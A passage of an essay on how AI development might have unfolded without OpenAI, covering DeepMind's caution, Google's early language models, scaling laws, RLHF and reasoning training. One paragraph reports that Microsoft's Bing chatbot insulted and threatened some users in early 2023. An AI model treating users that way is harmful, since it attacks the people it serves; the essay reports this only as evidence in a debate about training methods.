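His co-founder did not expect a long wait either. At the end of 2011, soon after DeepMind was founded, Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. OpenAI was founded four years later, so it can't be the reason he expected AGI so soon. His forecast was for the whole field and assumed that nothing drastic would interrupt progress, so it doesn't tell us what DeepMind would have achieved by itself.

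Google had bought DeepMind for several hundred million dollars, and its shareholders would eventually have wanted a return. This pressure may have been weak while search advertising paid for everything. Hassabis said at Davos in 2026 that he felt no immediate pressure to make knee-jerk decisions, according to Axios, at a time when OpenAI was expecting to lose $14 billion that year. The pressure is now stronger. Google reported in July 2026 that its free cash flow, the money left after paying for things like data centres, had turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004 (Albergotti 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). But Google is spending so much partly because it has competitors, and without them it would have had less to recoup.

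A company that needs profits can also seek them without pursuing AGI. If Google had wanted quick returns in 2018, it might well have put DeepMind's researchers to work on advertising and search.

### Google DeepMind since 2023

Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, within a few months of ChatGPT's release, and merged DeepMind with Google Brain under Hassabis. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Mallaby writes that Hassabis might have wished to slow progress toward AGI but "saw no choice but to rush forward". *The Infinity Man* finds this account plausible and perhaps also convenient.

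Hassabis proved good at moving quickly. He reorganised researchers into what he called strike teams, small groups that work on shared code towards a defined result. The method came from his years in the video game industry. Within two and a half years the Gemini models ranked above OpenAI's on standard tests, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, and OpenAI declared an internal "code red" to keep up with it.

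Google could not keep up that pace in 2026. Its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was months behind schedule by early August, and Google later shelved it. Albergotti estimated that Google's models were about six months behind the best at coding. Google released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, at first to a restricted group of users. Google did not slow down deliberately. The Millicosm review blames Hassabis for spreading DeepMind over weather forecasting, theorem proving and other speculative projects that haven't succeeded, while his rivals concentrated on language models.

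Google DeepMind's speed in these years looks very much like a response to rivals rather than its own inclination. Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind for the same owner before and after November 2022, and before then DeepMind had waited a year to publish even a paper on Gopher. Hassabis would agree that competition drove the change. In June 2026 he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" and worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

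But ChatGPT also revealed how many people wanted a chatbot, which would have been a reason to hurry even without a competitor. If Google had discovered this demand itself, for instance through a trial of Sparrow, it could have started selling the product and building data centres for it with no rival close behind. It would probably have done so more slowly, but we can't work out how much more slowly by comparing DeepMind before and after ChatGPT, because Google gained a rival and learned of the demand at the same time.

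Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer doubts this because most of the book's own evidence points to Altman and Musk starting one for reasons that had little to do with China or any other outside pressure. The reviewer's doubt seems justified when it comes to releasing models. DeepMind had working models but kept them back, and its head was advising caution before any competitor's success. The case that DeepMind would have been slower in its research is much weaker, because it depends on one large misjudgment about scaling and on a plan for the last stage of AGI that nobody got to try.

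It also depends on Hassabis staying in charge. On 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Two people who know his thinking told Albergotti that he had been drifting away from the daily work on Gemini for at least a year and that nobody forced him out. According to one Google executive, people inside the company felt the change would speed up AI. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reports that his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who answers to Pichai, promised to "double down" on Gemini, and that Google had recently disbanded the AlphaFold team. Without rivals, Google would have had less reason to make these changes, but it could still have made them whenever it decided that going faster was worthwhile.

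## Would Google have built large language models anyway?

DeepMind was late to work on language, but researchers at Google Brain had done so for years and had trained several large language models before OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Google clearly could have built something like GPT-3. It is less clear whether it would have done so without OpenAI's example, or whether it would have let the public use the result.

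### Google's models before GPT-3

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a model designed for translation. After three and a half days of training on eight GPUs, it scored 41.8 from English to French on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a machine's translation overlaps with human ones. That was a record for a single model, and training took a small fraction of the compute used for the best earlier systems.

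In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a general-purpose transformer for processing text. The researchers hid 15% of the word fragments in books and Wikipedia articles and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides. The larger version had 340 million parameters and took four days to train on 64 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task by training it a little further on labelled examples. BERT set records on eleven tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT-1.

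The BERT team studied GPT-1 closely. They gave their smaller model the same size and many of the same design choices, so that they could compare the two methods fairly and show that OpenAI's was weaker. GPT-1 read from left to right, so each word could draw only on the words before it, and Devlin and colleagues warned that this could be very harmful in tasks such as question answering. They were right on the tests of 2018. But a left-to-right model can write text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and a model trained to fill gaps, as BERT was, is poorly suited to that.

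A year later, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, which Google also trained on TPUs. Its largest version had 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2, and set records on most of the tests Google's researchers tried. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), they had compared many training methods and found that the best was to remove short runs of words and have the model restore them. T5 took text as input and produced text as output for every task, including translation, summarising, classification and even predicting numbers, which it wrote out as digits. But it still learned its tasks from labelled examples.

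### Meena

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, January 2020) described work much closer to what OpenAI was doing. Its chatbot, Meena, had 2.6 billion parameters and learned to predict the next word fragment of a reply from up to seven earlier turns of a conversation. Meena was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. The team wanted to know if a bigger network and more data would be enough to produce a good conversationalist, or if they would also have to add hand-built parts like those in most earlier chatbots.

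To evaluate Meena, Google's researchers paid workers to chat with it about anything they liked and judge whether each reply made sense. If it did, the workers also judged whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to almost anything, so it fails the second test. To show why they needed both tests, the researchers used a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific.

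A chatbot's score was the average of the two percentages. People talking to each other scored 86%. Meena scored 72% in its basic form and 79% after the team tuned how it chose replies and filtered out repetitions. The best of the other chatbots they tested scored 56%.

Meena was still much less capable than a person. The conversations ran to 28 turns at most, which left little room for difficult subjects, and in about a third of them the basic model began to repeat itself. More importantly, people gave higher conversation ratings to versions of Meena that were better at predicting the next fragment, and differences in prediction accounted for 93% of the variation in scores. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that better prediction might be enough to reach the human score. A team at Google therefore had good evidence, four months before GPT-3, that next-word prediction was worth pursuing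 further.

Google had also already done a training run on roughly the scale of GPT-3's. Meena trained for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores and went through its text 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly half of what GPT-3 used. OpenAI used its compute to train a network 67 times larger on far fewer tokens.

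### GShard and translation

About a month after GPT-3, *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee et al., 2020) described a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the Google model uses only a small part of its network at a time.

In an ordinary transformer, every fragment of text passes through all the main parts of the network. Each layer includes a block called a feed-forward network, which processes each fragment separately. In every other layer, GShard replaces this block with up to 2,048 alternatives called experts, spread across the same number of TPU cores. A small gating network scores the experts for each fragment and sends the fragment to at most the best two. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the expert with the higher score. This design is called a mixture of experts.

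Extra experts add parameters, but only two of them process each fragment, so the computation per fragment hardly grows. However, the chips have to send fragments to one another, and the gating network tends to pick the same few experts and leave the rest untrained. The researchers therefore added a penalty for uneven loads and limited how many fragments each expert could take. When they increased the model 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion parameters, training took only 3.6 times as much computing.

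Translation suited this design. Google wanted one model that could translate a hundred languages into English. Languages with little written text benefit from sharing a network, because what the model learns from one language helps with others. Languages with a lot of text can do worse, because a hundred languages share the same parameters, and extra experts reduce this problem by adding more. Translation was also a Google product, with 25 billion training examples and an agreed way of scoring the results. The 600-billion-parameter model averaged 44.3 BLEU, while separate models for each language averaged 30.8.

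The largest GShard model trained in four days on 2,048 TPU cores. For comparison, the team also trained an ordinary transformer with 2.3 billion parameters, which took six weeks on the same number of cores and translated less well. So in 2020 Google used more chip time on a baseline for a translation paper than it had used on Meena.

### Which models count as evidence

After GPT-3, Google's models kept growing. In *Switch Transformers* (January 2021), Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer simplified the mixture of experts by sending each fragment of text to a single expert. They trained models of up to a trillion parameters on TPUs, and these reached a given quality four times faster than the largest T5 did. They still trained their models to fill in missing words.

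Google announced LaMDA, Meena's successor, in May 2021. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 137 billion parameters that trained for almost 58 days on 1,024 TPU chips. It reports that increasing the model's size alone improved its conversation but did much less for its safety and factual accuracy. In April 2022 Google followed with PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 6,144 newer TPU chips. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) credits PaLM with record results in learning from a few examples, the ability that GPT-3 had made famous.

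| Date | Google | OpenAI | Parameters | Relation to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | | 0.2 billion | Before |
| June 2018 | | GPT-1 | 0.1 billion | |
| October 2018 | BERT | | 0.3 billion | Before |
| February 2019 | | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | |
| October 2019 | T5 | | 11 billion | Before |
| January 2020 | Meena | | 2.6 billion | Before |
| May 2020 | | GPT-3 | 175 billion | |
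| June 2020 | GShard | | 600 billion (experts) | Within weeks, but cites it |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | | Up to 1 trillion (experts) | Cites it |
| May 2021 (paper January 2022) | LaMDA | | 137 billion | Cites it |
| April 2022 | PaLM | | 540 billion | Cites it |

We can't infer from the last three models what Google would have done alone, because their makers knew that GPT-3 worked. Fedus and colleagues cite it as an example of successful large-scale training. Thoppilan and colleagues mention GPT-3 and Meena among the successes that led them to train LaMDA.

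GShard is a borderline case because its paper cites GPT-3 and the scaling laws that OpenAI had published in January 2020. But Google's researchers could hardly have written the software and collected the data in the month after GPT-3 appeared, and the method was much older. In January 2017, before the transformer or any GPT existed, Noam Shazeer, who later co-invented the transformer, and others at Google had built a mixture-of-experts language model with 69 billion parameters, according to Lepikhin and colleagues. Google had also trained a 6-billion-parameter translation transformer by 2019. So GShard is good evidence that Google would have built enormous networks whatever OpenAI did.

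OpenAI influenced even the Google models that came before GPT-3. The BERT team designed their model for comparison with GPT-1. The Meena team compared their model's size and training data with GPT-2's, and thanked Sutskever for comments on a draft. BERT, T5 and Meena are full evidence of where Google was heading if we imagine that OpenAI stopped after GPT-2, but somewhat weaker evidence if we imagine that it was never founded. In that second case, the best evidence is the transformer itself and the work on mixture-of-experts models.

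### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 can perform a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot learning. For example, if the prompt contains three short film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review with no label, the model continues the pattern and labels the fourth. Its parameters do not change, and nobody has trained it to judge film reviews. With a different prompt, the same network can translate a sentence or answer a question.

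*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, compared eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), average accuracy over 42 tests rose with size, and rose faster when the prompt contained examples. GPT-2 had mostly lacked the ability to use such examples. GPT-3 beat models trained specially for the task on some tests but not others. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a GPT-3 workshop, says participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

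Google had not shown a model that could take on new tasks from a prompt, as GPT-3 could. To use BERT or T5 for a new purpose, a specialist had to collect labelled examples and train the model again, whereas anyone who could write a prompt could try a new use of GPT-3 in a minute. GShard could only translate into English. Meena predicted the next word, as GPT-3 did, but it had learned only from social media conversations and could take in just 128 word fragments at a time, which left little room for worked examples.

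### How close was Google?

Google would not have needed a new idea to build a model capable of few-shot learning, which means learning a task from examples in the prompt. As far as anyone knows, a network gains this ability if it is large enough and has trained to predict the next word of varied text. Meena's team had the chips and a reason to want better prediction. LaMDA, the obvious next step, was about 50 times larger than Meena and trained on ordinary web pages as well as dialogue, so it could serve as a general language model before Google fine-tuned it for conversation. If the team would still have built LaMDA in a world without GPT-3, Google would have had a model capable of few-shot learning by about 2021 or 2022, and somebody there would probably have noticed that it had this ability.

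On the other hand, Google's best-known language researchers were pursuing different kinds of models from GPT-3. BERT and T5 both tested left-to-right prediction and found it inferior, but they judged models by their performance after fine-tuning, which doesn't measure GPT-3's main advantage. The GShard team valued efficiency and urged others to do the same, so they were unlikely to use months of chip time on a large ordinary transformer with no particular task in mind. Even after GPT-3, Fedus and colleagues kept training their largest models to fill in gaps in text.

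*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, written by a former DeepMind employee, describes GPT-3 as the significant innovation and says that the field has followed a playbook ever since. If that is right, a delay to GPT-3 would also have delayed most of what came after it.

Google would very probably have trained a model like GPT-3 eventually, and a delay of one to three years seems more likely than one of five or more. One team would have had to train a large model only to predict the next word in general text, and then test it on tasks it hadn't been trained to do. Meena's team was close to training such a model. But this is a guess about the interests of a few dozen researchers, so it could easily be wrong. If Shazeer and his colleagues had lost interest in chatbots in 2020, Google might have spent several more years improving translation and search with models that couldn't hold a conversation.

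### Why Google kept its chatbots private

Google could also have built such a model and kept it to itself, as it did with Meena and LaMDA. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who created Meena, had begun pressing for a public release by early 2021, and management stalled until they quit.

One reason Google held back from releasing a chatbot was the risk to its reputation. Shazeer told Business Insider (2023) that large companies worry about launching something that can say anything, and weigh "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain from it". He said Google did not believe a chatbot would be popular enough to justify the risk. Meena's team also suggested building Meena into Google's voice assistant. *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal,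 recounts that executives replied that Meena did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google had recently fired two prominent AI ethics researchers, and its executives were sensitive to criticism. A start-up like OpenAI had much less to lose. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that Pichai has said the risk was bigger for Google.

Accuracy was also a problem. Thoppilan and colleagues found that, even after extra training, reliable sources supported LaMDA's factual claims much less often than they supported people's. People use Google to find things out, so a Google chatbot that invented facts would have damaged the company's main product. In April 2026 Pichai said that Google had chosen not to go first because its internal systems were not reliable enough, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First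 But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

Search advertising gave Google another reason not to release a chatbot. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at the links and the ads beside them. Companies seldom discuss such reasons in public, so it is hard to judge how much this one mattered. But the subject was awkward for Google. At its developer conference in May 2023, Pichai showed off AI that drafted emails and edited photographs, but Fortune's reporter wrote that he "dances around" the future of search.

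Chatbot answers also took a lot of computing power to produce. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each fragment of text it writes, and the basic version of LaMDA wrote 16 candidate replies and kept one. A reply of 200 fragments therefore took almost 9 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about seven seconds on one of the chips that trained LaMDA, running at full speed. A billion such replies a day would have required more than 80,000 chips, about 80 times as many as Google used to train LaMDA. Google could have greatly reduced that number by generating a single draft or using a smaller model.

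Cost and lost advertising are reasons not to give a chatbot to everyone who searches, but weak reasons not to let a hundred thousand volunteers try one. Even a small trial put Google's reputation at risk, because one screenshot of an offensive answer could have made the news. This risk, along with doubt that anyone wanted a chatbot, probably explains most of the delay. Two months after ChatGPT's release, Fortune (2023) observed that Google was still more cautious about who could use its AI, and a spokesperson said the company was testing the technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

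### What could have changed Google's mind

In October 2025 Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV. He added that the chatbot still had a lot of issues. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI business, says in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that Google nearly launched first.

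Bard, which Google opened to some of the public in March 2023, ran on LaMDA, so Google had a working product within reach. But De Freitas and Shazeer had thought the same of an earlier version two years before, and management had still refused to release it. Pichai also has an interest in making the gap look small. His estimate applies only to a world where OpenAI releases GPT-3 but keeps ChatGPT private, since LaMDA's developers could learn from GPT-3.

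Before ChatGPT, Google showed signs of becoming less strict about public access to its chatbots. In August 2022 it began letting small groups try limited demonstrations of LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. If these users had kept coming back, Google would have learned that people enjoyed talking to a chatbot even when it made mistakes. Thoppilan and colleagues had found that a modest amount of human-labelled data and access to a search tool made LaMDA noticeably safer and more accurate, so the objection about accuracy was weakening each year. Cheaper chips would have weakened the objection about cost.

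The threat to search advertising would not have faded in the same way. Google had little reason to replace a profitable product with a less profitable one until a competitor threatened to do it first. Without OpenAI, that competitor could have been another large company or the start-up that De Freitas and Shazeer founded after leaving Google.

With no such competitor, Google would more likely have released its language models as features of its existing products, such as an email program that finishes your sentences or a word processor that drafts a letter. These features are easier to control than an open conversation, and they do not compete with search. Hundreds of millions of people might then have used a large language model by 2024 or 2025 without thinking of it as AI they could talk to.

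## Which of OpenAI's advances were also made elsewhere?

Google would probably have trained a model like GPT-3 eventually, but OpenAI also published scaling laws, used RLHF to train ChatGPT and released o1, its first reasoning model. If others were about to do these things anyway, removing OpenAI from history would change much less.

### How to tell whether work was independent

If another laboratory published a method before OpenAI did, the method did not depend on OpenAI. If the laboratory published later but worked without knowing about OpenAI's results, the method would have arrived anyway, at about the later date. Historians call this multiple discovery. But if the laboratory started only after OpenAI had shown a result, as DeepMind did with Gopher, we can't tell when it would have started on its own.

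Publication dates alone can't show whether another lab made an advance independently, so it helps to check whose work its researchers cited and where they had worked before. For example, Anthropic's early research can't count as independent, because the company's founders had done much of the same research at OpenAI. Shared mistakes are also useful evidence. Two labs may reach the same correct result separately, but if both make the same unusual mistake, one probably copied the other.

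### Scaling laws

Researchers score a language model by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word fragment that comes next. Most scaling laws are power laws, which means the loss falls by the same percentage each time a laboratory doubles the model's size, the amount of text or the compute.

Baidu measured scaling laws more than two years before OpenAI did. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained translation, language, image and speech models on larger and larger samples of data, using roughly 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. For models that predict the next word, the loss was proportional to D^−0.066, where D is the amount of text. Doubling the text therefore cut the loss by about 4.5%, and a 10% cut required about five times as much text.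 Two different network designs gave almost the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded that simply enlarging models and their training data was likely to improve results predictably, and suggested using the curves to plan how much computing to buy.

In September 2019, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined model size and data in one formula:

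error = a/D^α + b/N^β + c

N is the number of parameters. The first term is the error from having too little data, the second is the error from having too small a network, and c is the error that remains however large both become. The group, based mainly at MIT, fitted a version of this formula to small training runs and used it to predict the results of models with 16 times the parameters and eight times the data. The predictions were off by less than 5% on average, but the group's largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

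OpenAI's paper came four months later. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough text,

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. For a model of GPT-2's size, the formula gives a loss of about 2.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the correct next fragment. For 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, it gives about 1.6, or a typical probability of 20%. Before paying for a model 100 times larger, OpenAI could therefore use the formula to estimate how much better the model would predict text, but not what the better predictions would be useful for.

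At least two other groups independently found what OpenAI did, that error falls predictably with scale. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI describe Baidu's work as among the closest to their own, and add in a footnote that the paper from Rosenfeld's group appeared after they had finished. Rosenfeld's group was therefore working at the same time as OpenAI.

OpenAI did add a guide to allocating compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a laboratory has to choose between training a larger model and using more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into model size. Under their formula, a 100-fold increase in compute calls for a model about 29 times larger and about 3.5 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, links this advice to the development of very large models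 such as GPT-3.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, showed that the advice was wrong. The team trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a laboratory should make both about ten times larger. The team tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments of text. Training it took the same compute as Gopher, but it scored more than seven percentage points higher on an exam covering many school and professional subjects, and it was cheaper to run.

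Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the mistake partly on how OpenAI had set up its training runs. A training program usually makes large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones towards the end. OpenAI used the same schedule for every run and took many of its measurements partway through, when the adjustments were still large and the models did worse than they would have on a shorter schedule. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to OpenAI's leaving out of its count the parameters that convert words into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) got close to OpenAI's original answer by copying its settings, so the error came from the set-up and not from careless measurement.

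This mistake spread to other laboratories. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion fragments of text, fewer than two per parameter, while Chinchilla later used 20 per parameter. In the two years after GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and the Israeli company AI21's Jurassic model were each trained on 300 billion fragments, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 270 billion. Three other teams would be very unlikely to choose such similar and inefficient amounts of text without an example to follow, and Hoffmann and colleagues say that the field was following Kaplan's paper and GPT-3's training set-up.

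Without OpenAI, laboratories might have made a different mistake, increasing their training text faster than the size of their models. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that Baidu's measurements suggested this approach. Baidu had asked what size of model best fits a given body of text, which isn't quite the same as asking how to spend a budget, but its answer was nearer to DeepMind's than OpenAI's was. A company working from Baidu's figures might have built smaller models and trained them on more text. Those models would have performed better for the money, but a model with a few billion parameters might have attracted less attention than GPT-3 did.

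Baidu's knowledge also reached other companies when its researchers changed jobs. Dario Amodei had worked on Baidu's speech recognition system, which already showed a power law, before he went to OpenAI and guided Kaplan's project. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, who wrote Baidu's paper with seven others, were at Google by 2019, working on the language model T5. So in 2019 Google had far more chips than OpenAI, and it had people with first-hand knowledge of scaling laws.

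However, neither Baidu nor Google used scaling laws as a reason to build something like GPT-3. Baidu had known for two and a half years before GPT-3 that more text and larger models would reliably help. Unlike them, OpenAI was willing to risk millions of dollars on the trend continuing far beyond the models anyone had measured. It kept using the method afterwards. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

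### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People were training machines with human ratings years before OpenAI existed. In TAMER, a system from 2009, a person watches a program act and scores it positively or negatively, and the program learns to choose the actions it predicts will score well. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* proposed an improvement to TAMER in January 2017. It also mentions earlier work on a program that learned to behave in an online chat room from its users' reactions.

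These methods needed too much human attention for difficult tasks. A program may have to play a video game for thousands of hours before it plays well, and nobody can rate all of that. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second network to stand in for the person. People chose between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and the second network learned to give each clip a score, r, such that

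probability that a person prefers clip 1 = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal and 73% if clip 1 scores one point higher. The program could then practise against the second network for as long as necessary, while people occasionally answered a few more questions. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be very hard to specify in a formula. The program needed feedback on less than 1% of what it did.

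Christiano and colleagues say they followed the same basic approach as research published in 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was making it work with deep learning on much harder tasks. Of the six people who wrote the paper, two worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, and Jan Leike, who set out a larger research programme along these lines in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, before he joined OpenAI. DeepMind therefore had the method and people who cared about it, and would very likely have kept developing it without OpenAI.

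OpenAI led in applying RLHF to large language models. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a team there to do this, and it finished its first project in 2019. University groups in Germany were training small translation and summarising systems on human ratings at about the same time, so using feedback on text wasn't unique to OpenAI either. In March 2022, OpenAI published its paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers that people had written, then used RLHF to improve it. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

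Other laboratories were only weeks behind. Later in March, DeepMind published a model trained with human preferences to support its answers with quotations, and its chatbot Sparrow followed in September. Anthropic published its own work on a helpful and harmless assistant in April. But Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he worked on both DeepMind models, and Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and taken over the team there. Several of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, had worked on the earlier research at OpenAI. The three laboratories shared a research community, so the short gaps are almost no evidence of what any of them would have done alone.

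### Would someone else have used RLHF?

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against the criticism that it had sped up AI. He argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would use it. If either claim is right, OpenAI's early work on RLHF did little to make useful chatbots arrive sooner.

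Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it explained most of ChatGPT's success. He asked why, if it was so obviously going to happen, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half he said they'd had. GPT-3 actually appeared two and a half years before ChatGPT. He did not count Anthropic, because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano.

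Christiano replied that GPT-3 had improved a lot by the time it became ChatGPT, even apart from RLHF. More importantly, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and made it easy for anyone to use, when most people didn't know how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues.

DeepMind had trained two language models with human preferences before ChatGPT came out, so its models are an exception to Habryka's claim. But Irving worked on them, so they fail the test that Habryka applied to Anthropic. Habryka was right that nobody outside this small community had built a large chatbot with RLHF.

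That doesn't show that a chatbot needed it. Google's LaMDA could hold a reasonable conversation after training on examples that people had labelled, without reinforcement learning. But the chatbot that Microsoft launched for its search engine Bing in February 2023 insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took this as evidence that imitation alone does not produce a sellable product. He was relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, and another reply blamed poor training, because the Bing chatbot repeated itself in a way that LaMDA did not.

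Later experience has favoured Habryka's view of the technique's value. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) recalls that many companies doubted they needed RLHF even after ChatGPT, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a popular phrase. Instruction tuning, the method Christiano had in mind, trains a model to imitate good answers. According to Lambert, a series of papers claimed that a small amount of instruction tuning could match RLHF, but the companies that adopted RLHF early ended up ahead. Lambert has spent his career building such systems, so he has some reason to rate them highly. Still, if many companies doubted RLHF after seeing ChatGPT, they would probably not have rushed to use it without that example.

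Researchers soon found an easier way to get much the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In May 2023, a group at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The group derived it from the mathematics of RLHF, so it isn't an independent discovery. But it suggests that a company with a good language model and plenty of human ratings had several ways to use them. Without OpenAI, the first popular chatbot might have relied on imitating example replies and filtering out offensive ones. It would have been less pleasant to use, which would have given its makers a reason to look for a better method.

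### Reasoning training before o1

Google did much of the early research on reasoning. In January 2022, researchers at Google Brain introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They put a few examples in the prompt, worked step by step, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. On a set of school mathematics problems made by OpenAI, this raised the score of Google's largest model, PaLM, from 18% to 57% with no further training.

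Two months later, researchers at Stanford and Google turned this into a training method called STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The model attempts many questions and writes out its reasoning each time. The researchers keep the attempts that end in the right answer, train the model on them and repeat. If the model fails a question, they give it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Nobody has to write the reasoning by hand, because checking the final answer is enough.

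STaR has most of the logic of reasoning training, but it trained a small model, with 6 billion parameters, to produce short reasoning. Volunteers had built that model, GPT-J, as an open alternative to GPT-3. So even the work that came before o1 relied on things that OpenAI had made or inspired.

Other laboratories were closing in by 2024. In February, the Chinese company DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics. The model writes several answers to each problem, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. In July, DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems in a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Together with a geometry program, it performed at silver-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In August, researchers at Berkeley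 and Google DeepMind showed that a small model could beat one 14 times larger if it did more computation on each question.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Its competitors followed within months:

- DeepSeek opened a preview of its own reasoning model to the public in November.
- Google released an experimental "thinking" version of Gemini in December.
- DeepSeek published its finished model, R1, in January 2025, and in the same week another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar one called Kimi k1.5.

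The two Chinese papers provide some evidence of multiple discovery, since the companies arrived at broadly similar forms of reasoning training without, as far as anyone knows, working together. DeepSeek found that a model trained this way, with no human examples of reasoning, gradually began to write longer answers and revisit its mistakes. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%.

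The reinforcement learning that taught DeepSeek's model to reason took 147,000 hours of GPU time, according to Lambert, only about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to train the underlying language model. Any laboratory that could afford to train a strong language model could therefore afford to teach it to reason. The laboratories that didn't do this earlier must have lacked either a good enough model to start from or confidence that the method would work, rather than money.

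### What o1's announcement gave away

OpenAI did not publish its method. It showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to keep competitors from copying the full version. But competitors still learned a good deal from the announcement.

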